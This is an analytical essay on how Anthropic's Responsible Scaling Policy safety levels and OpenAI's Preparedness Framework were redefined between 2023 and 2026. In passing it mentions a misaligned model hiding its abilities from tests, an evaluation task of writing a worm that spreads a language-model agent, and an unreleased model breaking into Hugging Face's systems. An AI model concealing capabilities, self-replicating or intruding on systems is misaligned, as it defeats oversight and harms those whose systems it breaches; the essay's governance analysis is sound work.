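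Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the scheme, so it never officially placed a model in the range that worried Greenblatt. Its current recommendations to the industry support part of his concern. Once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that likely include automation, Anthropic recommends that developers protect weights even against attackers backed by leading states. It also recommends a strong argument that malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use the models to do catastrophic harm, and thinks the controls should bind even the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations, and they apply to a far more capable model than AI R&D-4 described. But they imply that Anthropic thinks theft and trusted insiders become central dangers at some point between an automated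 junior researcher and an automated research department. Anthropic did not identify that point in the changelog. For automated research, it did not show that the weaker standard was adequate over the whole range it covered.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also gave a different kind of reason for the exclusion, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Protection can be both unnecessary and out of reach, but the two reasons call for different responses from a reader, because missing protection is a concern only if it is needed.

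### Why the change came when it did

None of the changelog's reasons depends on an event in May 2025. Jailbreaks were already a known problem, and the number of people with access to the weights is very unlikely to have surprised Anthropic. Yet the company had published version 2.1 on 31 March with the old footnote intact, and 44 days later it decided that the footnote required too much.

The change has a plausible innocent explanation. To activate ASL-3 for the first time, Anthropic had to write a detailed threat model and match each control to a requirement, and people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they try to apply it. According to the activation report, Anthropic had consulted biosecurity experts, who stressed that weapons development takes a long time and that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. If that work persuaded Anthropic that insider theft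 was a minor danger, one would expect it to revise the footnote shortly before activation.

Greenblatt saw the change as weakening the requirement at the last minute so that Anthropic could meet it. His complaint holds to some extent even if the innocent explanation is true. Writing down a standard in advance is meant to stop a company from adjusting it to whatever it has managed to build by the time a model is ready. If Anthropic had made the same change in January, for the same reasons, outsiders could have judged it on those reasons alone. Because Anthropic made it eight days before a release, they couldn't tell whether the correction was considered or convenient. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion by explaining what it had learned since March, or by stating whether it met the old standard on the day it replaced it, but it did neither in the changelog.

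### Whether Anthropic was in breach before 14 May

Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security, or interim measures that gave equal assurance, such as an isolated network for the weights, as soon as it could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security at that point met the new footnote but not the old one, and he asked why it would otherwise have changed the footnote.

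He recognised that there were other possibilities. At least four orders of events fit the public record.

| What happened before the release | Breach? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic met the old standard and then relaxed it | No | An audit or Safeguards Report that tests its controls against the old footnote |
| It could not rule out the threshold before 14 May, and relied on interim measures until the new text took effect | No, if they gave equal assurance | The interim plan, which it had to share with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
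| It made the capability decision on or after 14 May | No | A dated Capability Report and record of the decision |
| It made the decision before 14 May, with neither the old standard nor adequate interim measures in place | Yes | The same dated records, with no matching safeguards, or a report of noncompliance from staff |

The first order of events is plausible if the old standard was achievable but burdensome. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one participant gave examples of strict protection. A second person, chosen at random, might have to inspect every command a researcher runs on the weights, or the company might have to cut its offices and data centres off from the internet. A company could tolerate that for a few weeks and then decide that the danger didn't justify the burden. Temporary measures of the same kind would produce the second order of events.

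A late capability decision would have complied with the letter of Anthropic's policy, but Greenblatt thought it would look especially bad if the company had delayed the decision until the requirements were weaker. A good-faith delay is easier to imagine because Anthropic had already decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 protections whatever the tests showed, so it was under less pressure to settle the model's status quickly.

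The activation report also shows some signs of unfinished work. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among Anthropic's next steps and mentions that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the company's original ASL-3 design. Any honest security team could write something similar, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic fell short of the old requirement. Its later admission that it had not achieved protection against sophisticated insiders is slightly stronger evidence. But the same sentence also covers nation-state attackers, and the old footnote required Anthropic only to mitigate most insider risk, not to stop every sophisticated insider.

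Even a full set of documents might not settle whether Anthropic complied. "Most insider risk" is ambiguous enough that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had the final say, could have concluded in good faith that it did, while a stricter reader of the same evidence concluded that it didn't. The policy also required Anthropic to act "promptly" to reduce interim risk but didn't specify a number of days, so people could disagree about whether a short gap broke the policy. A clear breach is possible but unproven, and the eight days alone don't make it more likely than not.

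Greenblatt did not think a temporary shortfall in one model's security would be a serious problem. He guessed that the AI models of the time, with no safeguards, would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year, a large number but far short of human extinction. He also noted that the weapons threshold was supposed to include some margin for caution. He thought other companies had made worse commitments. In his view, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to have crossed an equivalent threshold, and had much weaker protections. He gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes. But he was troubled that outsiders had to take the company's compliance on trust, which he thought would be a poor arrangement once models became far more dangerous.

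### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's later statements do little to show which of the four possibilities is true. In the November 2025 exchange with Habryka, both of Anthropic's defenders argued that the company complied with the new footnote, and neither addressed the days before 14 May.

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year, and to publish information from time to time about internal reports of possible noncompliance. Such a review could at least have established when the company made the capability decision and whether it had an interim plan. As of late May 2026, Anthropic had posted no findings about the May 2025 activation on its page of policy updates.

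That silence is at most mildly reassuring. Anthropic had volunteered much smaller lapses in 2024, including evaluations that were three days late, but a company can only report the lapses it notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* revealed a long lapse on the deployment side of ASL-3. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 contractors had access. The risk report adds that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse.

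The episode gives some support to Anthropic's view that theft is not the most likely way for people to get an unguarded model, although this time the cause was a setting, not a jailbreak. It also weakens any inference from the company's silence about May 2025, because one of the main ASL-3 protections Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4 was missing for tens of thousands of users for eleven months.

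## How other parts of the ASL scheme changed, 2023 to 2026

The insider footnote was one of many edits. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and changed every part of what a safety level is, from the meaning of the term to what happens when the company falls short. Several changes made the scheme stricter. Most of the changes came in two rewrites, version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 3.0 in February 2026.

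### What "ASL" refers to

Anthropic (2023) meant "ASL" mainly as a name for safety measures, but the main text of version 1.0 defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 as classes of models with certain abilities. Using the term both ways caused few problems as long as each class of model corresponded to one set of measures.

In version 2.0, Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to refer only to safeguards. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the term had previously also referred to models, and that separating the two would let it match particular safeguards to particular abilities. This was mostly a clarification, since redefining the term didn't itself change what any model needed, but it did change what an outsider could infer from the label. Claude Opus 4 was an "ASL-3 model" in 2025 because of its safeguards, whether or not it had the abilities that call for them.

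Version 3.0 went further by using ASLs only for the protections Anthropic maintains for existing models, so the current policy has no ASL-4. Anthropic had found that listing specific controls for future abilities was "overly rigid", and it prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk and the attackers that argument should cover.

### Attackers and controls

In 2023, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to be able to steal an ASL-3 model's weights, and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic didn't define significant expense, and a sum that would deter a small country might not deter a large one. But the promise about states covered all of them, including any that specifically targeted Anthropic.

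Version 2.0 changed which attackers are in scope. The list in version 2.1 puts state programmes that target Anthropic specifically out of scope. If such a programme could steal from a company cheaply, the company would fail the 2023 requirement but meet the later one, so the change weakened the required protection against these attackers.

Anthropic called the change a clarification. A footnote in version 1.0 gives this some support, since it left measures against strengthening states' destructive abilities to higher levels. But the promise about states is hard to read as a drafting accident, because Anthropic included it in both the summary table and the list of ASL-3 commitments, and the security appendix called for "some defense against state-level attackers".

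Under the same heading in the changelog, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers. Its reason was that models at this level had not yet reached harmful abilities, so copying them was not dangerous. That seems right, but it is a reason to drop a requirement rather than to clarify one.

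Anthropic also changed how it described the defences. Version 1.0 required it to keep a strict inventory of all the software components used to develop and deploy an ASL-3 model, and to keep logs of the model's inputs and outputs in internal use for at least 30 days. Anthropic also expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to break the safeguards. In version 2.0, it replaced detailed safeguards with overall standards and requirements for showing that it met them. It called the result "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and said it wanted room to adapt as it learned more.

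### Whether version 2.0 was vaguer or more precise

The software inventory illustrates the complaint that ASL-3 became vaguer. In 2023, Anthropic committed to the inventory as one of its security measures. In October 2024, it instead listed the inventory in the non-binding plans published alongside version 2.0, together with SLSA, a framework for verifying where software comes from. The company still intended to do the work, but an outsider could no longer call a missing inventory a breach.

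The 2023 controls, however, were less exact than they look. Anthropic called them "security themes" and presented them as a preview of a longer list. A company can also complete a checklist and still have a weakness that nobody thought to list. Naming the attackers gives a security team something to test against, and being "highly protected" against a named group is arguably a clearer goal than making theft "unlikely".

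Anthropic described the attackers it was defending against more precisely, but was less precise about how it would defend against them. This may well have helped people inside the company. It probably left outsiders worse off, because they can ask whether a control exists but can't judge an outcome without access to the systems.

Running the contractor platforms without bioweapon filters for eleven months would almost certainly have violated version 1.0, the 2023 text, which required automated detection of misuse even for internal use, including training and other research. From version 2.0, Anthropic required intensive red-teaming only for general access. For internal use, safety testing, and sufficiently trusted users, it asked for "a combination of access controls and monitoring". Whether the same lapse breached that wording depends on how far Anthropic could trust 50,000 contractors and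 whether its remaining controls were enough.

### Autonomy and the safety buffer

In 2023, a model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for this with tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. It listed five placeholder tasks, one of which was to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five.

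In version 2.0 this threshold became a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead Anthropic to test the model further and speed up its preparations, but would not by itself require ASL-3. Taken alone, this change weakened the requirement, because a model that passed three tasks and was otherwise harmless would previously have needed ASL-3 but no longer did.

Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it worked out the threat, and that it now believed abilities at that level did not require ASL-3. The explanation is credible because Anthropic had partly conceded the point in 2023, when it wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world or get past even simple security measures. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, so the list of triggers became looser in one respect and stricter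 in another.

The rule for deciding that a model was still safe also changed. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous, so that a model that only just avoided the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level.

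In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and asked for informal estimates. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Removing the number made the rule looser. But Anthropic also took on the burden of proof, and a model that passed every listed test could now still count as too close. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and said its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It thus removed a requirement it had not fully met. Critics suspect it did the same with the insider footnote, but without disclosing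 the shortfall.

### The chemical and biological thresholds

The ASL-3 weapons threshold has kept most of its wording since version 2.2, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones. A model that could help only with radiological weapons would therefore no longer meet it. Anthropic also added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although in 2023 Anthropic required ASL-3 red-teaming to cover them.

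The next threshold up has changed more. Anthropic introduced it in version 2.1 for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In version 3.3 (May 2026), Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets it if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

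The new threshold is harder to meet than version 2.1's in one way: a model must be able to replace a scarce expert, not just give substantial help. But the team it helps no longer has to belong to a state, so a model useful only to private groups can now qualify.

Anthropic's commitment at this threshold has weakened. In version 2.1, this was one of the thresholds that required safeguards beyond ASL-3. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" over a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It includes much stronger security only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

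Anthropic has so far gone beyond this requirement. It determined in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model in September 2026, that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but the company still applied the expanded biological safeguards.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any other. In version 2.1, it split the threshold into two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. On its public page, Anthropic described the April edits as minor and said they did not significantly change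 the policy's substance. But in the changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold to better fit the original intent.

Version 3.4, in July, addressed a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count. The pace must now be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

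Suppose progress on some scale previously peaked at 10 points a year, would have slowed to 6 without AI, and is now 13 with it. AI has more than doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met because that requires doubling the earlier peak, to 20. Someone who read the earlier text as being only about how much difference AI makes would have said the threshold was met.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next. A flat pace of progress could stay flat. The distinction is sensible, but a flat pace that depends on AI could still be dangerous if people can't oversee the work.

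The timing invites the same suspicion as in May 2025. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's August Risk Report covers its models up to 15 July, one week later. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version. METR called it plausible that the acceleration had reached the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. With the figure so close to the threshold, small choices about what to compare it with could determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

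If Anthropic narrowed the threshold to stay below it, the benefit didn't last. On 10 November, as Zinner also reports, the company said in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because under the policy Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. In 2023 the trigger depended on what one model could do, but now it can also depend on how fast the whole company is progressing.

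### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This commitment was central to the design because it kept the rules one level ahead of the models. Version 1.0 also required a pause near the next level, which could not end until Anthropic had defined that level.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released its first model under ASL-3. It explained in the changelog that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and that defining the next set of evaluations each time "would add unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

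After the release of Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had gone back on the 2023 commitment. Anthropic replied that it had defined the ASL-4 thresholds.

The reply is correct about thresholds. Version 2.1 describes abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, including helping state weapons programmes and dramatically accelerating research. Anthropic had also openly removed the old promise before the release, giving a reason in a changelog entry.

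But Lovely was right that Anthropic had promised more than thresholds. The 2023 text includes a commitment to define ASL-4 capabilities "along with warning sign evaluation protocols", which means tests and rules for running them. Anthropic can set a threshold, which states what ability would be dangerous, years before it has an evaluation to find out whether a model has that ability. Designing the tests is the harder part, as Anthropic predicted in 2023 when it warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might hide its abilities.

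The dispute is harder to follow because the meaning of "ASL" changed. In 2023, "ASL-4 evaluations" were tests for a kind of model. After version 2.0, ASL-4 referred only to a set of safeguards, and "ASL-4 thresholds" was shorthand for the abilities that would require them. A reader who didn't know this could think Anthropic's reply covered the whole original promise. Anthropic's short public note on version 2.1 wouldn't have helped, because it mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

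Dropping the promise weakened the scheme in practice, because reconsidering a list is much easier than designing tests for abilities that no model yet has.

### Reports and outside review

The scheme has become stricter mostly in the evidence that Anthropic must produce. Version 1.0 required the company to share evaluation results with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and with the public where possible. Version 2.0 added formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal critique and input from outside experts.

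Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports. Under the current rules, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must describe Anthropic's protections, discuss whether they work, and explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. Earlier versions of the policy did not require a regular public account of this kind.

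In some cases Anthropic must let an outside organisation see an almost unredacted report and comment on it publicly. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can criticise it as long as they protect confidential information. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4, by contrast, reduced the number of people who can check whether the public version of the report is fair. Anthropic previously had to share the full report with all staff who have regular clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

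The rule on compulsory outside review also has a gap. Review is required when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its expected progress had met the threshold, but not that any existing model had. Read literally, the rule may not yet require review, which is very unlikely to be its purpose, since it was meant for this stage of AI development. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

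### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment, and version 3.4 contains no similar promise about finances.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause would have the greatest downsides and when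 many people would most want one.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it was likely enough to prepare for. Supporters of the rewrite can add that the promise was never as firm as many people thought, because Anthropic could always revise the policy. It warned from the start that it might loosen the rules in an emergency, and later warned that it might also do so if competitors went ahead without similar safeguards.

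Those warnings weaken the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. But they described exceptions, and Anthropic would have had to decide that one applied and defend the decision. Under version 3.0, it can continue without an exception. The new reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its 2023 statement that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

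Anthropic has put some checks on its new argument that its models add little to a danger others have already created. If it relies heavily on this argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is cautiously favourable. Its reviewers thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. They valued the Risk Reports and published safety goals, but noted that both still rest largely on Anthropic's own word. They worried most that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything adequate in return.

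The argument from honesty is strong if Anthropic would have abandoned the promise under pressure, because the promise would then have misled regulators and employees who planned around it. But a promise can also change what a company does by making it harder to back down, and giving it up before it is tested means nobody finds out whether the company would have kept it.

Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still pause if it chooses. In late November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to proceed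 safely.

The decision is evidence that a company may hold back a release without a binding commitment. But it is narrower than the 2023 promise, because a company that holds back a release can still train the next model. The policy doesn't require this pause, so it also doesn't set any conditions for ending it.

### The changes side by side

| Part of the level | Earlier text | Later text | Direction | Stated reason |
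|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ASL" | Safeguards, and also models (1.0) | Safeguards only (2.0) | Clarification | Match safeguards to particular abilities |
| Meaning of "ASL" | Includes standards for future models (2.2) | Protections now in place (3.0) | Weakening: no fixed future standard | Lists of controls are too rigid |
| Attackers | States cannot steal weights "without significant expense" (1.0) | State programmes targeting Anthropic out of scope (list in 2.1) | Weakening | Described as a clarification |
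| Controls | Specific measures (1.0) | Outcomes to achieve (2.0) | Mixed | Flexibility |
| Autonomy trigger | Passing half the tasks requires ASL-3 (1.0) | Passing leads to more testing (2.0) | Weakening | Abilities at that level don't need ASL-3 |
| Proof of safety | Fixed tests with a sixfold buffer (1.0) | Affirmative case, informal estimates (2.0) | Mixed | Fixed tests go out of date |
| Novel-weapons trigger | Substantial help to a state programme (2.1) | Substitute for a world-leading specialist (3.3) | Mixed | Track the threat better |
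| Automated-research trigger | Two years' progress in one (3.0) | Double both the expected pace and the record pace without AI (3.4) | Narrower on some readings | Capture self-improvement |
| Next level | Define ASL-4 evaluations before training ASL-3 models (1.0) | Reconsider thresholds at each upgrade (2.1) | Weakening in practice | Unnecessary complexity |
| Evidence | Results to the board, and to the public where possible (1.0) | Regular public Risk Reports, some outside review (3.0) | Strengthening | Transparency and accountability |
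| Consequence | Pause if safeguards are not ready (1.0) | Delay only in certain competitive situations (3.0) | Weakening | One company can't make the industry safe |

### What "ASL-3" means in late 2026

Version 3.4 was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November 2026, and no later one appears to have followed by early December. In it, Anthropic uses "ASL-3 protections" as the name for a set of measures that it already has, and links the phrase to its announcement of May 2025. The measures are:

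- filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers
- controls on which trusted users can have exemptions from the filters
- red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and intelligence about threats
- "a number of noteworthy security controls"

Anthropic promises to keep these measures at least as strong over time, although the details may change. This constrains Anthropic, because it can't keep the promise by lowering the standard to match whatever it has built. The promise also provides a fixed point of comparison for the filters.

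The security half is much less detailed. It omits the earlier list of attackers and the footnote on insiders, so the policy no longer specifies whom ASL-3 security should keep out. The industry recommendation for this threshold is precautions against opportunistic theft, a lower goal than high protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies. A company could keep every control it had in May 2025 and still become easier to steal from as attackers improve. A reader would then struggle to tell whether it had kept the promise to be "equally or more robust".

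The ASL name also appears less often in Anthropic's more recent documents. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still divided its models into those with ASL-2 protections and those with ASL-3 protections. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", its newer label for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It listed filters, access controls, rewards for finding jailbreaks and security against theft, but didn't call them ASL-3. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, also used CB-1 and referred to "expanded biological safeguards".

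CB-1 refers to an ability rather than a set of protections like ASL-3, so the new label doesn't replace the old one. To find out what ASL-3 protects against today, a reader has to start with the May 2025 activation report and follow the changes through each Risk Report since.

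## Risk levels redefined by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features that developers' policies share. OpenAI's revisions are the most similar to Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept the names of two risk levels but changed what they mean. Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds vaguer, and xAI mostly softened its promises.

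### What "High" and "Critical" describe at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model got two ratings per category. For the pre-mitigation rating, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards, including versions trained for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation rating, it ran the same tests with safeguards in place.

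A model's rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect it against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower with them. So OpenAI could still release a model that was critical without safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to medium.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "High" and "Critical" only for what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open a new kind of route. OpenAI dropped its separate rating of the risk that remains after safeguards. Instead, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

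| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label describe? | Risk, rated without safeguards and again with them | Ability, regardless of safeguards |
| Can OpenAI release a model that is High without safeguards? | Yes, if safeguards bring it down to medium | Yes, if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Can it release a model that is Critical without safeguards? | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
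| Can it keep developing a model that is Critical without safeguards? | Yes, if safeguards bring it down to high | Not until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; the model then needs adequate safeguards throughout development |

OpenAI's old release limit applied to a model's risk with safeguards, whereas "critical" now refers to its ability without them. The two meanings are easy to confuse, as in Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if this did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

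By the test applied to Anthropic's insider footnote, the new release rule is stricter for some models and looser for others. Imagine a model that refuses every dangerous question in the tests, but has a weakness that determined users could exploit. If the testers missed the weakness, the model could have rated medium and qualified for release in 2023. Under version 2, OpenAI should look for separate evidence that the refusals are robust, so the model is more likely to fail. A second hypothetical model answers dangerous questions, but OpenAI monitors its users and bans them before they get far. It would probably have rated high in 2023, because monitoring does not change the answers. Under version 2 it could pass, because OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard.

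OpenAI has a good argument for the change. In its change log, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and the first example shows why. But the old rule set a clearer limit, because OpenAI had defined medium risk for each category. An outsider who saw a post-mitigation rating of high would have known that OpenAI could not release the model. Outsiders now have to decide whether they agree with OpenAI that its safeguards are sufficient.

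### How capable a model must be to reach each level

OpenAI also changed the abilities that qualify a model for each label, and for cyberattacks it made both High and Critical easier to reach. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, OpenAI narrowed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model could previously qualify for High with high-value exploits against hardened targets, and can now qualify by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" ones. These changes strengthened the framework because OpenAI has to add protections sooner.

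For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, OpenAI mostly raised the thresholds. A model that could help anyone make a known weapon was Critical in 2023, but is only High in version 2. The 2023 definition of High also covered a model that enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a weak one. In version 2, help with new threats counts only toward Critical, and only if the threats are highly dangerous. The first change follows from OpenAI's new definition of Critical as a new kind of danger, which excludes known weapons. Neither change is among the twelve items in the change log.

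OpenAI made its weapons threshold stricter in one respect by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were current tools, each new generation of AI would make the next look less dangerous.

The threshold for automated research is harder to compare, because OpenAI also reorganised the category around it. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Under version 2, it must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. An AI system that took eight weeks would be 2.5 times as fast as in 2024 and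 fail the speed test, but it might well have met the 2023 definition.

### The categories and levels that OpenAI openly dropped

OpenAI was more open about its changes to the categories. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, it explained that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. It split the old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement as a main category and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a new list of "Research Categories". It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. The Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, so some abilities that used to have a rating no longer do. Readers of the new version can see that the rating scale for persuasion is gone, but because the word "Critical" is still there, they may not check whether its meaning has changed.

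OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, explaining in the change log that they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower. The explanation may still describe OpenAI's practice accurately. OpenAI reported in version 2 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks without safeguards, so the limit had probably never blocked a release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, defended the lower levels because they gave people a scale for comparing models.

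In the announcement, OpenAI put the changes to High and Critical under the heading "Clarified capability levels". It stated the new requirements plainly there, but did not mention that it had removed the old limit on risk after safeguards.

### The first model to reach Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a detailed list of security controls for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

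In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and let other work continue.

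Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less specific. The company planned to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but it did not redefine High or Critical. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical under the April 2025 threshold and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

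The August announcement therefore did not change the definition of either label, but OpenAI began to specify what Critical requires. It isolated the systems that run code written by the model and designed its network controls so that one breach could not by itself give a model access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored the model's full chains of reasoning and actions, and tested the model's alignment before allowing internal use. OpenAI described these measures in blog posts about Astra rather than in a general standard for Critical models.

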